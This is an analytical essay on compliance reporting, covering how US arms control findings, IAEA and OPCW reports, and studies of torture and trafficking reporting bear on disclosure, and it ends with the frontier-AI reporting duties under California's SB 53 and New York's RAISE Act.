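The department's silence in April 2025 has several possible explanations. Officials may have put the evidence in the secret annex, or reached their conclusion only later. They may also have thought a 2020 event fell outside an edition about 2024, though the carry-forward rule would have required them to keep discussing any issue they had already reported. The least flattering explanation is that DiNanno made a stronger claim in a speech than the intelligence director would have accepted in the report. A 2026 edition with a clear finding of non-adherence would have helped settle this, because it would have needed the director's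 concurrence.

### Thin evidence and political drafting

Critics have complained about the report from opposite directions. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. The Federation of American Scientists criticized the 2020 edition for blaming others on little evidence. It also stressed that the report came out while the administration was abandoning arms control agreements and hinting at new nuclear tests.

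A more specific charge concerns the section on Iran in what appears to be the 2019 edition. The Antiwar.com article *State Dept Misses Congressional Deadline to Explain Iran Report Discrepancies* reported that intelligence officials considered the section "skewed" in a way that could justify military action, and that the department had missed a deadline to explain the discrepancies to Congress. The website campaigns against war and didn't publish the underlying assessments, so the article is weak evidence about who was right. But if the officials described the dispute accurately, the intelligence director's concurrence, which is meant to prevent such skewing, failed to do so.

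The usual argument for publishing little evidence is that details would expose sources. If the department published an intercepted order from a Chinese test site, China could identify the line the United States was monitoring and stop using it. To allow for this, the statute requires a detailed summary of the intelligence on possible non-compliance at least in the classified annexes. Members of the six committees can read these and question the officials who wrote them.

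Secrecy can also make the public record misleading. According to the 2025 edition, the report has addressed Iran's biological compliance every year since 1993. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that Russia was the only country in the 2018 biological chapter. Both can be true if that year's report discussed Iran in an unpublished annex. A reader comparing the public editions for 2018 and 2019 would have thought that several countries had suddenly become suspects.

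The 2021 report, issued under President Biden, found that Russia violates the biological convention, and the 2025 report, issued under President Trump, repeated the finding in almost the same words. Neither administration is likely to have invented a finding that both reported, which is some evidence against the charge that each administration writes what suits it. The finding could still be wrong, since the same intelligence agencies supplied the evidence both times.

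A country that disagrees with its grade has no formal way to contest it. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes an international body that would rate parties to the convention on a graduated scale and let them appeal. An appeal would require the assessor to defend its reasoning to someone else. But unless the US government shared some of its intelligence, the body would have to grade Russia and Iran without the evidence that the American findings depend on.

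## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A government that accuses another of cheating has to show its evidence to persuade anyone who doesn't already trust it, but publishing that evidence can expose intelligence sources, reveal a firm's business secrets, or spread dangerous knowledge. For example, a precise account of how one state solved a problem in making nerve agent could help another state trying to make it.

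During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba helped President Kennedy win support at home and put pressure on Moscow. But the CIA concluded the next year that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence, according to Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*.

Officials therefore often publish part of what they know. The table compares four ways of doing this.

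| Method | Example | Who sees more | What other readers get | What they can still check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified annexes | US arms control report | Six committees of Congress | Grades and an unclassified account | Facts taken from open sources |
| Short statement from a confidential report | Nuclear safeguards | IAEA member states | Conclusions, mostly by group of states | Changes in the groups from year to year |
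| Protected categories of data | Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff and other parties | General figures | Those figures against national reports |
| Aggregation and anonymity | Older IAEA reports to member states | IAEA staff | Success rates and unnamed failures | How often inspectors met their goals |

### Classified annexes

Readers can check more of the US report in some entries than in others. In its 2025 entry on North Korea's nuclear work, the U.S. State Department relied partly on IAEA reporting that a reactor at Yongbyon had stopped for about two months, long enough to refuel it, and on North Korean state media photographs of Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant. Anyone can look these up. In the biological entry, the department asserts that North Korea has a national weapons programme but names no source for that claim.

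Several chapters also carry a notice that more information may be available at a higher classification. Because the notice applies to a whole chapter, a reader can't tell whether any such information exists or which country it concerns.

### The confidential safeguards report

Each year the IAEA's staff give its Board a Safeguards Implementation Report on the previous year. The *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) asked the Board to take note of the whole document but to release only the Safeguards Statement, its background and a summary. The rest normally stays with member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013), the unpublished part evaluates how well states and inspectors did their work. Readers of the public statement therefore get the conclusions without much of the information needed to judge them.

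*Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Goldschmidt, 2013) describes the leaked full report for 2012. Twenty-two states with an additional protocol had sent none of the declarations it required that year. The agency named states whose accounting reports were more than forty days late, including Thailand (81 per cent of its reports) and Brazil (18 per cent). But it did not name the "several" states that had delayed inspectors, limited their work or restricted environmental sampling, although Goldschmidt considered these actions a much more important warning sign.

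Goldschmidt wanted the confidential report to name states that obstructed inspectors deliberately and without good reason. If a state's problems might point to undeclared nuclear material, he thought the IAEA should perhaps name the state publicly. But a state criticized publicly over a disputed sample might cooperate even less. The IAEA already names some states that do well, such as Morocco, which it announced had received the broader conclusion for the first time for 2024.

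Confidential reports that go to every member state often don't stay confidential. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that the Associated Press saw a confidential IAEA report on Iran about five months after the June 2025 attacks. The website Iran Watch has posted a report from the same period that the agency had marked "For official use only".

### Protected industry data

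The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex lets a state designate the information it supplies as confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can also do so if disclosure could damage the state or the treaty's implementation. The OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. As far as possible, they store plant data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

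Other parties still receive the annual declarations, because the Annex entitles them to the data they need to be assured of one another's compliance. The public gets general information that the parties have agreed to release, plus anything a state agrees to release about itself.

A journalist who discovers a factory making thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, can't check with the OPCW whether the state declared it. Another party's government can check, but it may have no interest in raising the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex protects honest firms' secrets, but it also makes undeclared sites harder for outsiders to spot. During an inspection, a state may protect confidential information, but it must still show that it is complying.

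### Aggregation and anonymity

The IAEA once gave its member states more detail on inspectors' performance without naming the countries inspected. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), by a former head of the agency's safeguards department, compares editions of the implementation report. The report for 2000 gave the number of facilities of each type where inspectors had completed the checks needed to conclude that no significant quantity of nuclear material was missing. They fully met this goal at 158 of 182 power reactors and three of four reprocessing plants. The agency also analysed each failure without identifying the facility or country.

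A broken camera can cause such a failure, so the failure isn't evidence of diversion. But the figures let member states see how much work supported a favourable conclusion. Anonymity was weaker for rare types of facility, since a reader who knew the four reprocessing plants could tell that the failure was at one of them.

For 2010, the agency published a single measure of objectives met for each type of facility, within broad groups of states, but for 2015 it published none. Governments could see that inspectors had made 580 inspections at power reactors in the largest group of states, but not how many reactors had met their objectives. Heinonen attributes some of the change to a new approach that evaluates each state as a whole. But the agency still set minimum goals for facilities, so it could have kept publishing the results without naming anyone.

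### When inspections reveal too much

A state can also keep evidence from reaching an inspector. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) assume that arming is expensive, so rivals could both gain from agreeing not to do it. They also assume that a state will cheat if it expects to get away with it, and that inspections can reveal more than whether it is cheating. Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

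Leaving out the discount for delay, their condition for deterring secret cheating is roughly:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapons in one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses if monitors catch it or its new weapons become known. G is the gain from having the weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

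With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, monitors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need almost 88 per cent. If any monitoring with a detection rate above 60 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

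Dual-use technology makes the problem worse because inspectors have to look more closely to tell weapons work from civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree.

One of Coe and Vaynman's main cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and recordings of his meetings show Iraqi officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

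The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how inspectors can learn less and still verify a deal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own sensitive sites. It later proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

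There is good evidence that this trade-off blocked some agreements, but weaker evidence on how many. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that doesn't mean the trade-off caused that much of it. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group to show that inspections could have satisfied Washington. But that group worked after the invasion, so it is a poor guide to what Saddam's government could have shown while in power.

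States may have other reasons to refuse a deal. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that governments use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or reduce the risk of war. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through a deal, though its rival would have to accept an inferior position. In a later book, Vaynman adds that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible.

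Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could see everything and report only whether the state complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the inspection teams.

### When governments keep evidence of violations secret

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson write about governments that have evidence of someone else's violation. Publishing the evidence can bring pressure on the violator, but can also help the violator hide better. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. US officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept the information to themselves.

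The same problem affects commercial data. South Korea refused to disclose the input costs needed to settle a shipbuilding dispute with the EU, saying that disclosure would hurt its firms. Other governments couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation.

Carnegie and Carson see two problems with removing the sensitive details and publishing only the conclusion. Investigators often need the details. Peacekeepers, for example, can't verify a bare claim that someone broke a ceasefire. Readers may also suspect manipulation, because they know the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome.

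Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, propose giving sensitive evidence to an international body that can keep it secret, check it and publish its own conclusions. The body needs good security and a reputation for impartiality. They report that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute, because additional protocols may also have discouraged secret building, and nobody can count facilities that remain hidden.

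Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers intelligence sharing critical to verification, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and inspectorates. But the accused state can't properly answer evidence it hasn't seen. Governments also choose which violations to report, so even an impartial body may receive evidence mainly about their enemies. Shared intelligence can also leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments to be able to hack into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that secrecy doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes sharing less damaging.

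Governments may also stay silent about violations for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can encourage further violations. A state that learns cheating is common may expect less disgrace if it cheats, and one that learns of a neighbour's weapons programme may start its own. They found that US leaders obscured other countries' nuclear violations when those leaders thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would lead more states to break the rules. But frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone enforces those rules.

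The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, gives the less flattering explanation that Washington avoids calling out violations in order to protect the arms control process. When a government says only that it must protect its sources, the public can't rule out either of these other motives.

### Questions for an official with a sensitive fact

Suppose an informant tells a government that a foreign plant made 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, although its state declared only 6. The false figure kept the plant below the 10-tonne threshold for routine inspection. Only three people at the plant know the true amount. An official deciding what to publish could ask the following questions in order.

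1. Does the finding depend on this fact? The official can delete the informant's figure from the draft and grade the case again. If shipping records already prove that the declaration was false, the report doesn't need the figure.
2. Can open sources confirm it? Customs data might show that more than 6 tonnes left the plant. The official could cite the data instead, unless the record is so obscure that citing it would reveal that someone had told the government where to look.
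3. Can a trusted body see it? The government could brief a few OPCW officials or request a challenge inspection, so that the plant's own records become the evidence. Inspectors would need to examine a wide range of records, because going straight to the right ledger could expose the informant.
4. What must the public text say about the gap? If the finding still depends on the figure, the government should disclose that it is relying on unpublished evidence, how confident it is and whether anyone outside the government has reviewed that evidence. (California's AI law similarly requires developers to describe and justify their redactions.) If even this would point to one of the three people, the case belongs in a classified annex, and the public text shouldn't describe the state as compliant.

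## Acting on a finding, and whether reports change conduct

A finding of violation seldom obliges a government to punish anyone. The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Who decides | Does a finding compel it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Either government | No, though some treaties let one party insist on a meeting | US–Russian meetings about a missile, 2016 and 2017 |
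| Public naming | Secretary of State, with the intelligence director's concurrence | Yes under US law, as far as practicable | Annual US arms control report |
| Hearings | Committees of Congress | No | House hearings on the same missile |
| Countermeasures | The government harmed by the breach | No, but international law permits them within limits | Nuclear data withheld from Russia, 2023 |
| Sanctions | President or Congress; Security Council for UN sanctions | Depends on the law | Measures against named foreign suppliers |
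| Referral to the Security Council | The IAEA's Board, for nuclear safeguards | Yes, but without a deadline | Iran, 2026 |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | For the United States, the President | No | The missile treaty, 2019 |

(National authorities can also fine firms that break domestic law, including the state laws on AI.)

US law mostly responds to a finding or suspicion of a breach by requiring more reporting. For example, when the President refers a suspected breach that the annual report missed, the Secretary of State has 60 days to send Congress an assessment. Congress could make findings more threatening by attaching automatic penalties to them, but officials who didn't want to impose a penalty might then avoid making a finding, or report only a "compliance concern", which is a milder grade.

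### The missile treaty, 2014 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It didn't cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

US officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, began to mention it to members of Congress in late 2011 and raised it with Russia in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). In July 2014 the State Department publicly found that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, but it didn't name the missile or give its evidence. President Obama wrote to President Putin, and the two governments met that September. Russia denied the violation, complained about the lack of evidence and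 accused the United States of violating the treaty.

In December 2014 Congress gave the President 90 days to report on how the violation had harmed US and allied security, how he planned to resolve it, and whether the United States should remain in the treaty if the violation continued. It also ordered briefings every six months and prompt notice of any deployment. The U.S. Code's *Report on non-compliance by the Russian Federation of its obligations* separately orders a report on the same violation. Over the next three years, Congress demanded plans for military responses and withheld $10 million from the President's executive office until the Pentagon made progress on them. It then ordered a programme to develop an American missile in the banned range.

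The public finding helped Congress do this. Some members had known about the problem for years, and Congress had already passed a law urging the President to act. But from July 2014 members could quote an official determination without revealing anything from a private briefing, and they quoted it in the December law.

The government released the details slowly:

| When | What US officials made public | What followed |
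|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | A violation involving an unnamed cruise missile | Russia denied it |
| 2015 and 2016 | Every missile of that type was illegal, as were its launchers | Russia still denied it |
| Late 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 | Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that its range was illegal |
| April 2018 | The kinds of evidence given to Russia, including test coordinates and company names | In October, NATO's head called a violation "the most plausible assessment" |
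| November 2018 | How Russia had combined two kinds of flight test | Four days later, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding |
| August 2019 | More background, in the annual report | The treaty had already ended |

Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the explanation in November. He said that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

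Other factors besides this evidence may have contributed to NATO's endorsement. The United States had been briefing its allies privately for years, and by then it had announced that it was leaving the treaty, which gave the allies a reason to show unity.

It is harder to show that publicity restrained Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told a House committee in December 2015 that Russia knew its programme had been exposed and wasn't free to pursue it without constraint. The Congressional Research Service linked this exposure to Russia not yet having deployed the missile. But Russia evidently deployed it a year later. Coats said Russia had completed the missile's flight tests by 2015, so it may simply have needed another year to build missiles and train crews. At best, exposure seems to have delayed deployment.

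Naming the missile had a clearer effect, because Russia could no longer deny that it existed. Russian officials instead described it as an upgraded short-range missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range. In January 2019 they showed its canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. US officials stayed away, arguing that seeing the canister couldn't establish the missile's range. The dispute was now about something specific, but Russia still hadn't returned to compliance.

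The finding also doesn't explain when the United States withdrew. The Obama administration accepted the finding and tried to preserve the treaty, as did the Trump administration until October 2018, when Trump announced the withdrawal. He cited both Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party to the treaty. In December his Secretary of State gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) reported that the State Department published that year's compliance report on 22 August, too late for its extra detail to influence the decision.

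### New START, 2022 to 2026

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties verified compliance through inspections, data exchanges and notifications.

Russia refused a US inspection in August 2022. In January 2023 the State Department accused Russia of not complying with New START in its yearly report to Congress on the treaty, according to the law journal note *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. In February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia said it would still observe the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles.

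The State Department considered the suspension legally invalid, which meant that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four responses:

- From 30 March, the United States withheld its twice-yearly update on its nuclear forces, after confirming that Russia wouldn't send its own.
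- From 1 June, it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers.
- It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- It stopped providing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. The department said its measures were proportionate and reversible, and that it would drop them if Russia complied. It also continued to observe the treaty's central limits and to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

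The measures put little pressure on Russia. Russia hadn't announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020, so the loss of visas changed nothing in practice. The United States already owed Russia no telemetry, because the two sides had to agree each year on how many launches to share it for, and Russia had refused to meet. Losing the data updates and notifications mattered more, but Russia had already given up receiving them by ending its own side of the exchange. On 2 June a State Department official said that Russia had "refused to change their current course" in talks the previous week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

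Public reporting played a different role here than in the missile case. Russia had openly stopped taking part in verification, so the State Department had no secret to reveal. Its finding provided the legal basis for the countermeasures, because without a prior Russian violation, withholding the data would itself have broken the treaty. In May 2023 the department also published totals for US forces, which were a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia and gave outsiders no information about the Russian arsenal.

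Russia hadn't returned to full verification when New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On the day of expiry, Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension, and six days later Russia repeated that it would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side can now use treaty inspections to check the other.

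### The selection problem

The two cases can't show what Russia would have done if the State Department had published nothing. Researchers studying human rights and human trafficking can compare many more countries, but states that report well may be the ones that would have complied anyway.

Suppose that 60 of a treaty's 100 parties would keep its rules whether or not they reported, and the other 40 would break them either way. If 50 of the first group and 10 of the second file reports, then 50 of the 60 states that report comply (83 per cent), compared with 10 of the 40 that don't report (25 per cent). Reporting looks very effective, although it hasn't changed any state's conduct.

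The bias can begin when governments decide whether to join. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* treats joining the UN Convention Against Torture and complying with it as choices made together. Effective courts may make a government keep its promises, so where courts are effective, a government that intends to break them has more reason not to join.

### Self-reporting on torture

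Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tried to correct for selection bias using data on 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Each party must report at least every four years to a committee of experts, which questions the party's officials and publishes recommendations.

The study first estimated how likely each state was to be reviewed each year, given its wealth, institutions, human rights record and similar factors. It then gave more weight to states whose review history was unexpected, such as one that seemed unlikely to report but did. This reduces the influence of states that report because they already have good institutions. Finally, it compared human rights scores two years after each review. The scores are in standard deviations and cover abuses such as torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention.

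A single review was associated with an improvement of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero. But one more review in a continuing series was associated with an improvement of 0.235, slightly less than Argentina's gain of 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers and reforming the federal police.

Weighting can correct only for factors that researchers measure. The 2019 study calculates that its result would lose significance at the 5 per cent level if reviewed states were already better by a little over 0.1 for unmeasured reasons. That is about two-fifths of the estimated effect, so a moderate hidden difference would be enough. Such a difference is plausible, because *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), by the same authors, found that whether governments submitted reports depended heavily on their commitment to human rights and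 their institutional capacity, as well as on their neighbours' practices. The 2019 study adjusts for indicators of these factors, but a government's willingness to reform is hard to measure.

Creamer and Simmons think that reporting works mainly by helping people inside the country put pressure on their government. The committee typically receives more than five alternative accounts for every state report, many from campaign groups, and uses them to question officials. The result is therefore a poor guide to the biological weapons returns, which no committee reviews. Outsiders also know less about weapons work than former prisoners know about torture, because people living near a laboratory can't tell what is in its fermenters. Creamer and Simmons expect less effect in stable autocracies, where people who mobilise against the government risk repression. Their study supports adding repeated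 expert review to the biological returns more than it supports the returns in their present form.

### Public grades on human trafficking

Since 2001 the State Department has graded other governments' efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The first report rated 79 countries, and later reports covered almost every country.

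Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, asked whether the grades led countries to criminalise trafficking. They used data for 2000 to 2011 and a Cox model, which compares the rates at which countries without a full law pass one. After accounting for factors such as civil liberties and neighbouring countries' laws, they found that countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in any given year as countries outside it. Countries on the watch list were also more likely to do so.

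The researchers also tested whether the department had chosen countries that were about to act anyway. Countries tended to enter the report earlier if they had more trafficking and if information about them was easier to get. US aid, trade and national wealth didn't predict entry. Countries with the worst grades were more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made reform less likely. They were also more likely to have ratified a UN agreement that requires such laws, so the researchers controlled for ratification. These checks make selection a less convincing explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that their statistics can't prove causation. The report also soon covered nearly every country, which left few ungraded countries for comparison in later years.

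Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy*, a commentary based on Kelley's later book, maps the spread of trafficking laws from 2001 to 2014. States were also joining the UN agreement over the same period, so the maps can't show how much of the spread was due to the grades.

Passing a law is a visible step that a government can take without ending the conduct the law forbids. The closest equivalents for dual-use technology are passing laws to implement a weapons treaty, filing overdue declarations and accepting fuller inspections. There is slight evidence of a similar effect in nuclear safeguards, where four states left the group with the original small-quantities protocol in the year after the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions about that group. But the agency had wanted states to make that change for years, and there is no comparison group.

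The trafficking result is much weaker support for the idea that a bad grade makes a government abandon a secret weapons programme. Leaders may value such a programme highly, and they can deny that it exists. The annual arms control report also doesn't grade every country on a common scale, so a government can't see itself falling behind its neighbours. From 2004, the trafficking grades also affected access to US aid, although sanctions rarely followed.

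### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), including hygiene grades in restaurant windows. They argued that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when the organisation notices those decisions and responds. For example, diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, and the owner sees customers leave. Because the book compares cases, it doesn't provide a single effect size for disclosure.

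Few readers of an arms control report face a choice as simple as the diner's. A licensing officer comes closest, since a finding about a foreign laboratory bears directly on whether to approve the export of a fermenter to it. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and it used those bills to respond to the missile finding. Both examples suggest that a report is more useful if it reaches officials before they decide and gives them enough detail to act on, though neither shows that the accused government will change its conduct.

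Direct evidence on weapons is thin partly because researchers can't reliably observe whether states comply. They can look up whether a country has passed a trafficking law, but a well-hidden weapons programme looks the same in the data as compliance. The State Department also writes mostly about states it already suspects, so a simple comparison with unnamed states could make public findings look harmful even if they did some good.

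## What AI developers must report, to whom and when

California was the first US state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on the dangers of their products. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The developer writes the report under all these rules, so it is a declaration, like a chemical firm's annual return.

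SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
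- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form don't count. A fall in a company's share price isn't property damage either.

### Whether a developer is covered

Suppose a company trains a model with 600 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

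6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The company then spends 2.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. That brings the total to 9.7 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 doesn't require the company to report when it releases the model.

Six months later, the company fine-tunes the model with another 0.5 × 10^25 operations. Under the statute, the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That total is now 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which makes the updated version a frontier model and the company a frontier developer. The company may have been a frontier developer earlier, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold.

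The heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, and the threshold is 500 million dollars. The law adds the revenue of the company's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the company, is under its control or shares an owner with it. If the company took in 420 million dollars and a subsidiary took in 130 million, the total would be 550 million and the company would be a large frontier developer. The revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control wouldn't count.

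These rules leave gaps. If the company had published its model for anyone to download and an unrelated firm had done the last round of fine-tuning, the resulting model would have taken 1.02 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither firm would have used that many. California defines a frontier developer by the computation that the person has used or intends to use, so probably neither firm would be covered. The revenue test also exempts a laboratory from the heavier duties if it has billions from investors but few customers, however capable its model is.

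Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has crossed the computing threshold. An inspector can weigh a chemical, but outsiders have to estimate the number of operations used in training from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

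### The framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The statute requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally.

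The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but the statute doesn't require a particular level of safety. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. It supports the law's general approach, and some contributors now work for California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

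The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. It could therefore weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change up to a month later. The statute doesn't require developers to keep old versions online, so outsiders who want to track such changes should save dated copies.

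### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report has seven items, none of which requires them to mention a danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

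A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The company in the example would have to publish both parts for its updated model but would have published neither for the earlier version, even though the two might have similar capabilities.

Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already published with new models. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires some of what developers were already doing, which makes it harder for them to stop when the results are embarrassing.

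Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This excludes using it inside the company or giving it to outsiders mainly for development or testing. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months before it had to publish a report. Large developers must, however, send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use.

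The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it. For chemical firms, by contrast, the regulator sets the quantities that trigger a report.

### Redactions

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

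Suppose the company tested whether its model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The full report gives the laboratory method and the steps at which the model helped. The company could remove these details on public safety grounds and add a note that it had withheld a test method because someone could misuse it. A reader would then know that the company had done the test and roughly what was missing.

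Under SB 53, the unredacted version stays with the developer unless investigators obtain it, whereas the secret annexes of the US arms control report go to Congress. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years, which matters mainly because it preserves evidence for an investigation.

A developer can also leave out far more than it redacts, because the report only has to contain summaries of the risk assessments. A company that publishes a page of test results with one figure blacked out must justify the redaction, but it doesn't have to explain anything if it writes only that the model gave beginners "limited help". An absence of redactions is therefore weak evidence that a developer has been open.

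### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The legislature's version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The official text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page shows that the amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one whose requirements are much closer to California's.

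New York and California now use the same thresholds. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, a condition that California's SB 53 doesn't contain. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That department regulates banks and insurers, while California's confidential reports go to an emergency agency. The New York law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and includes rulemaking powers that could make the duties more specific.

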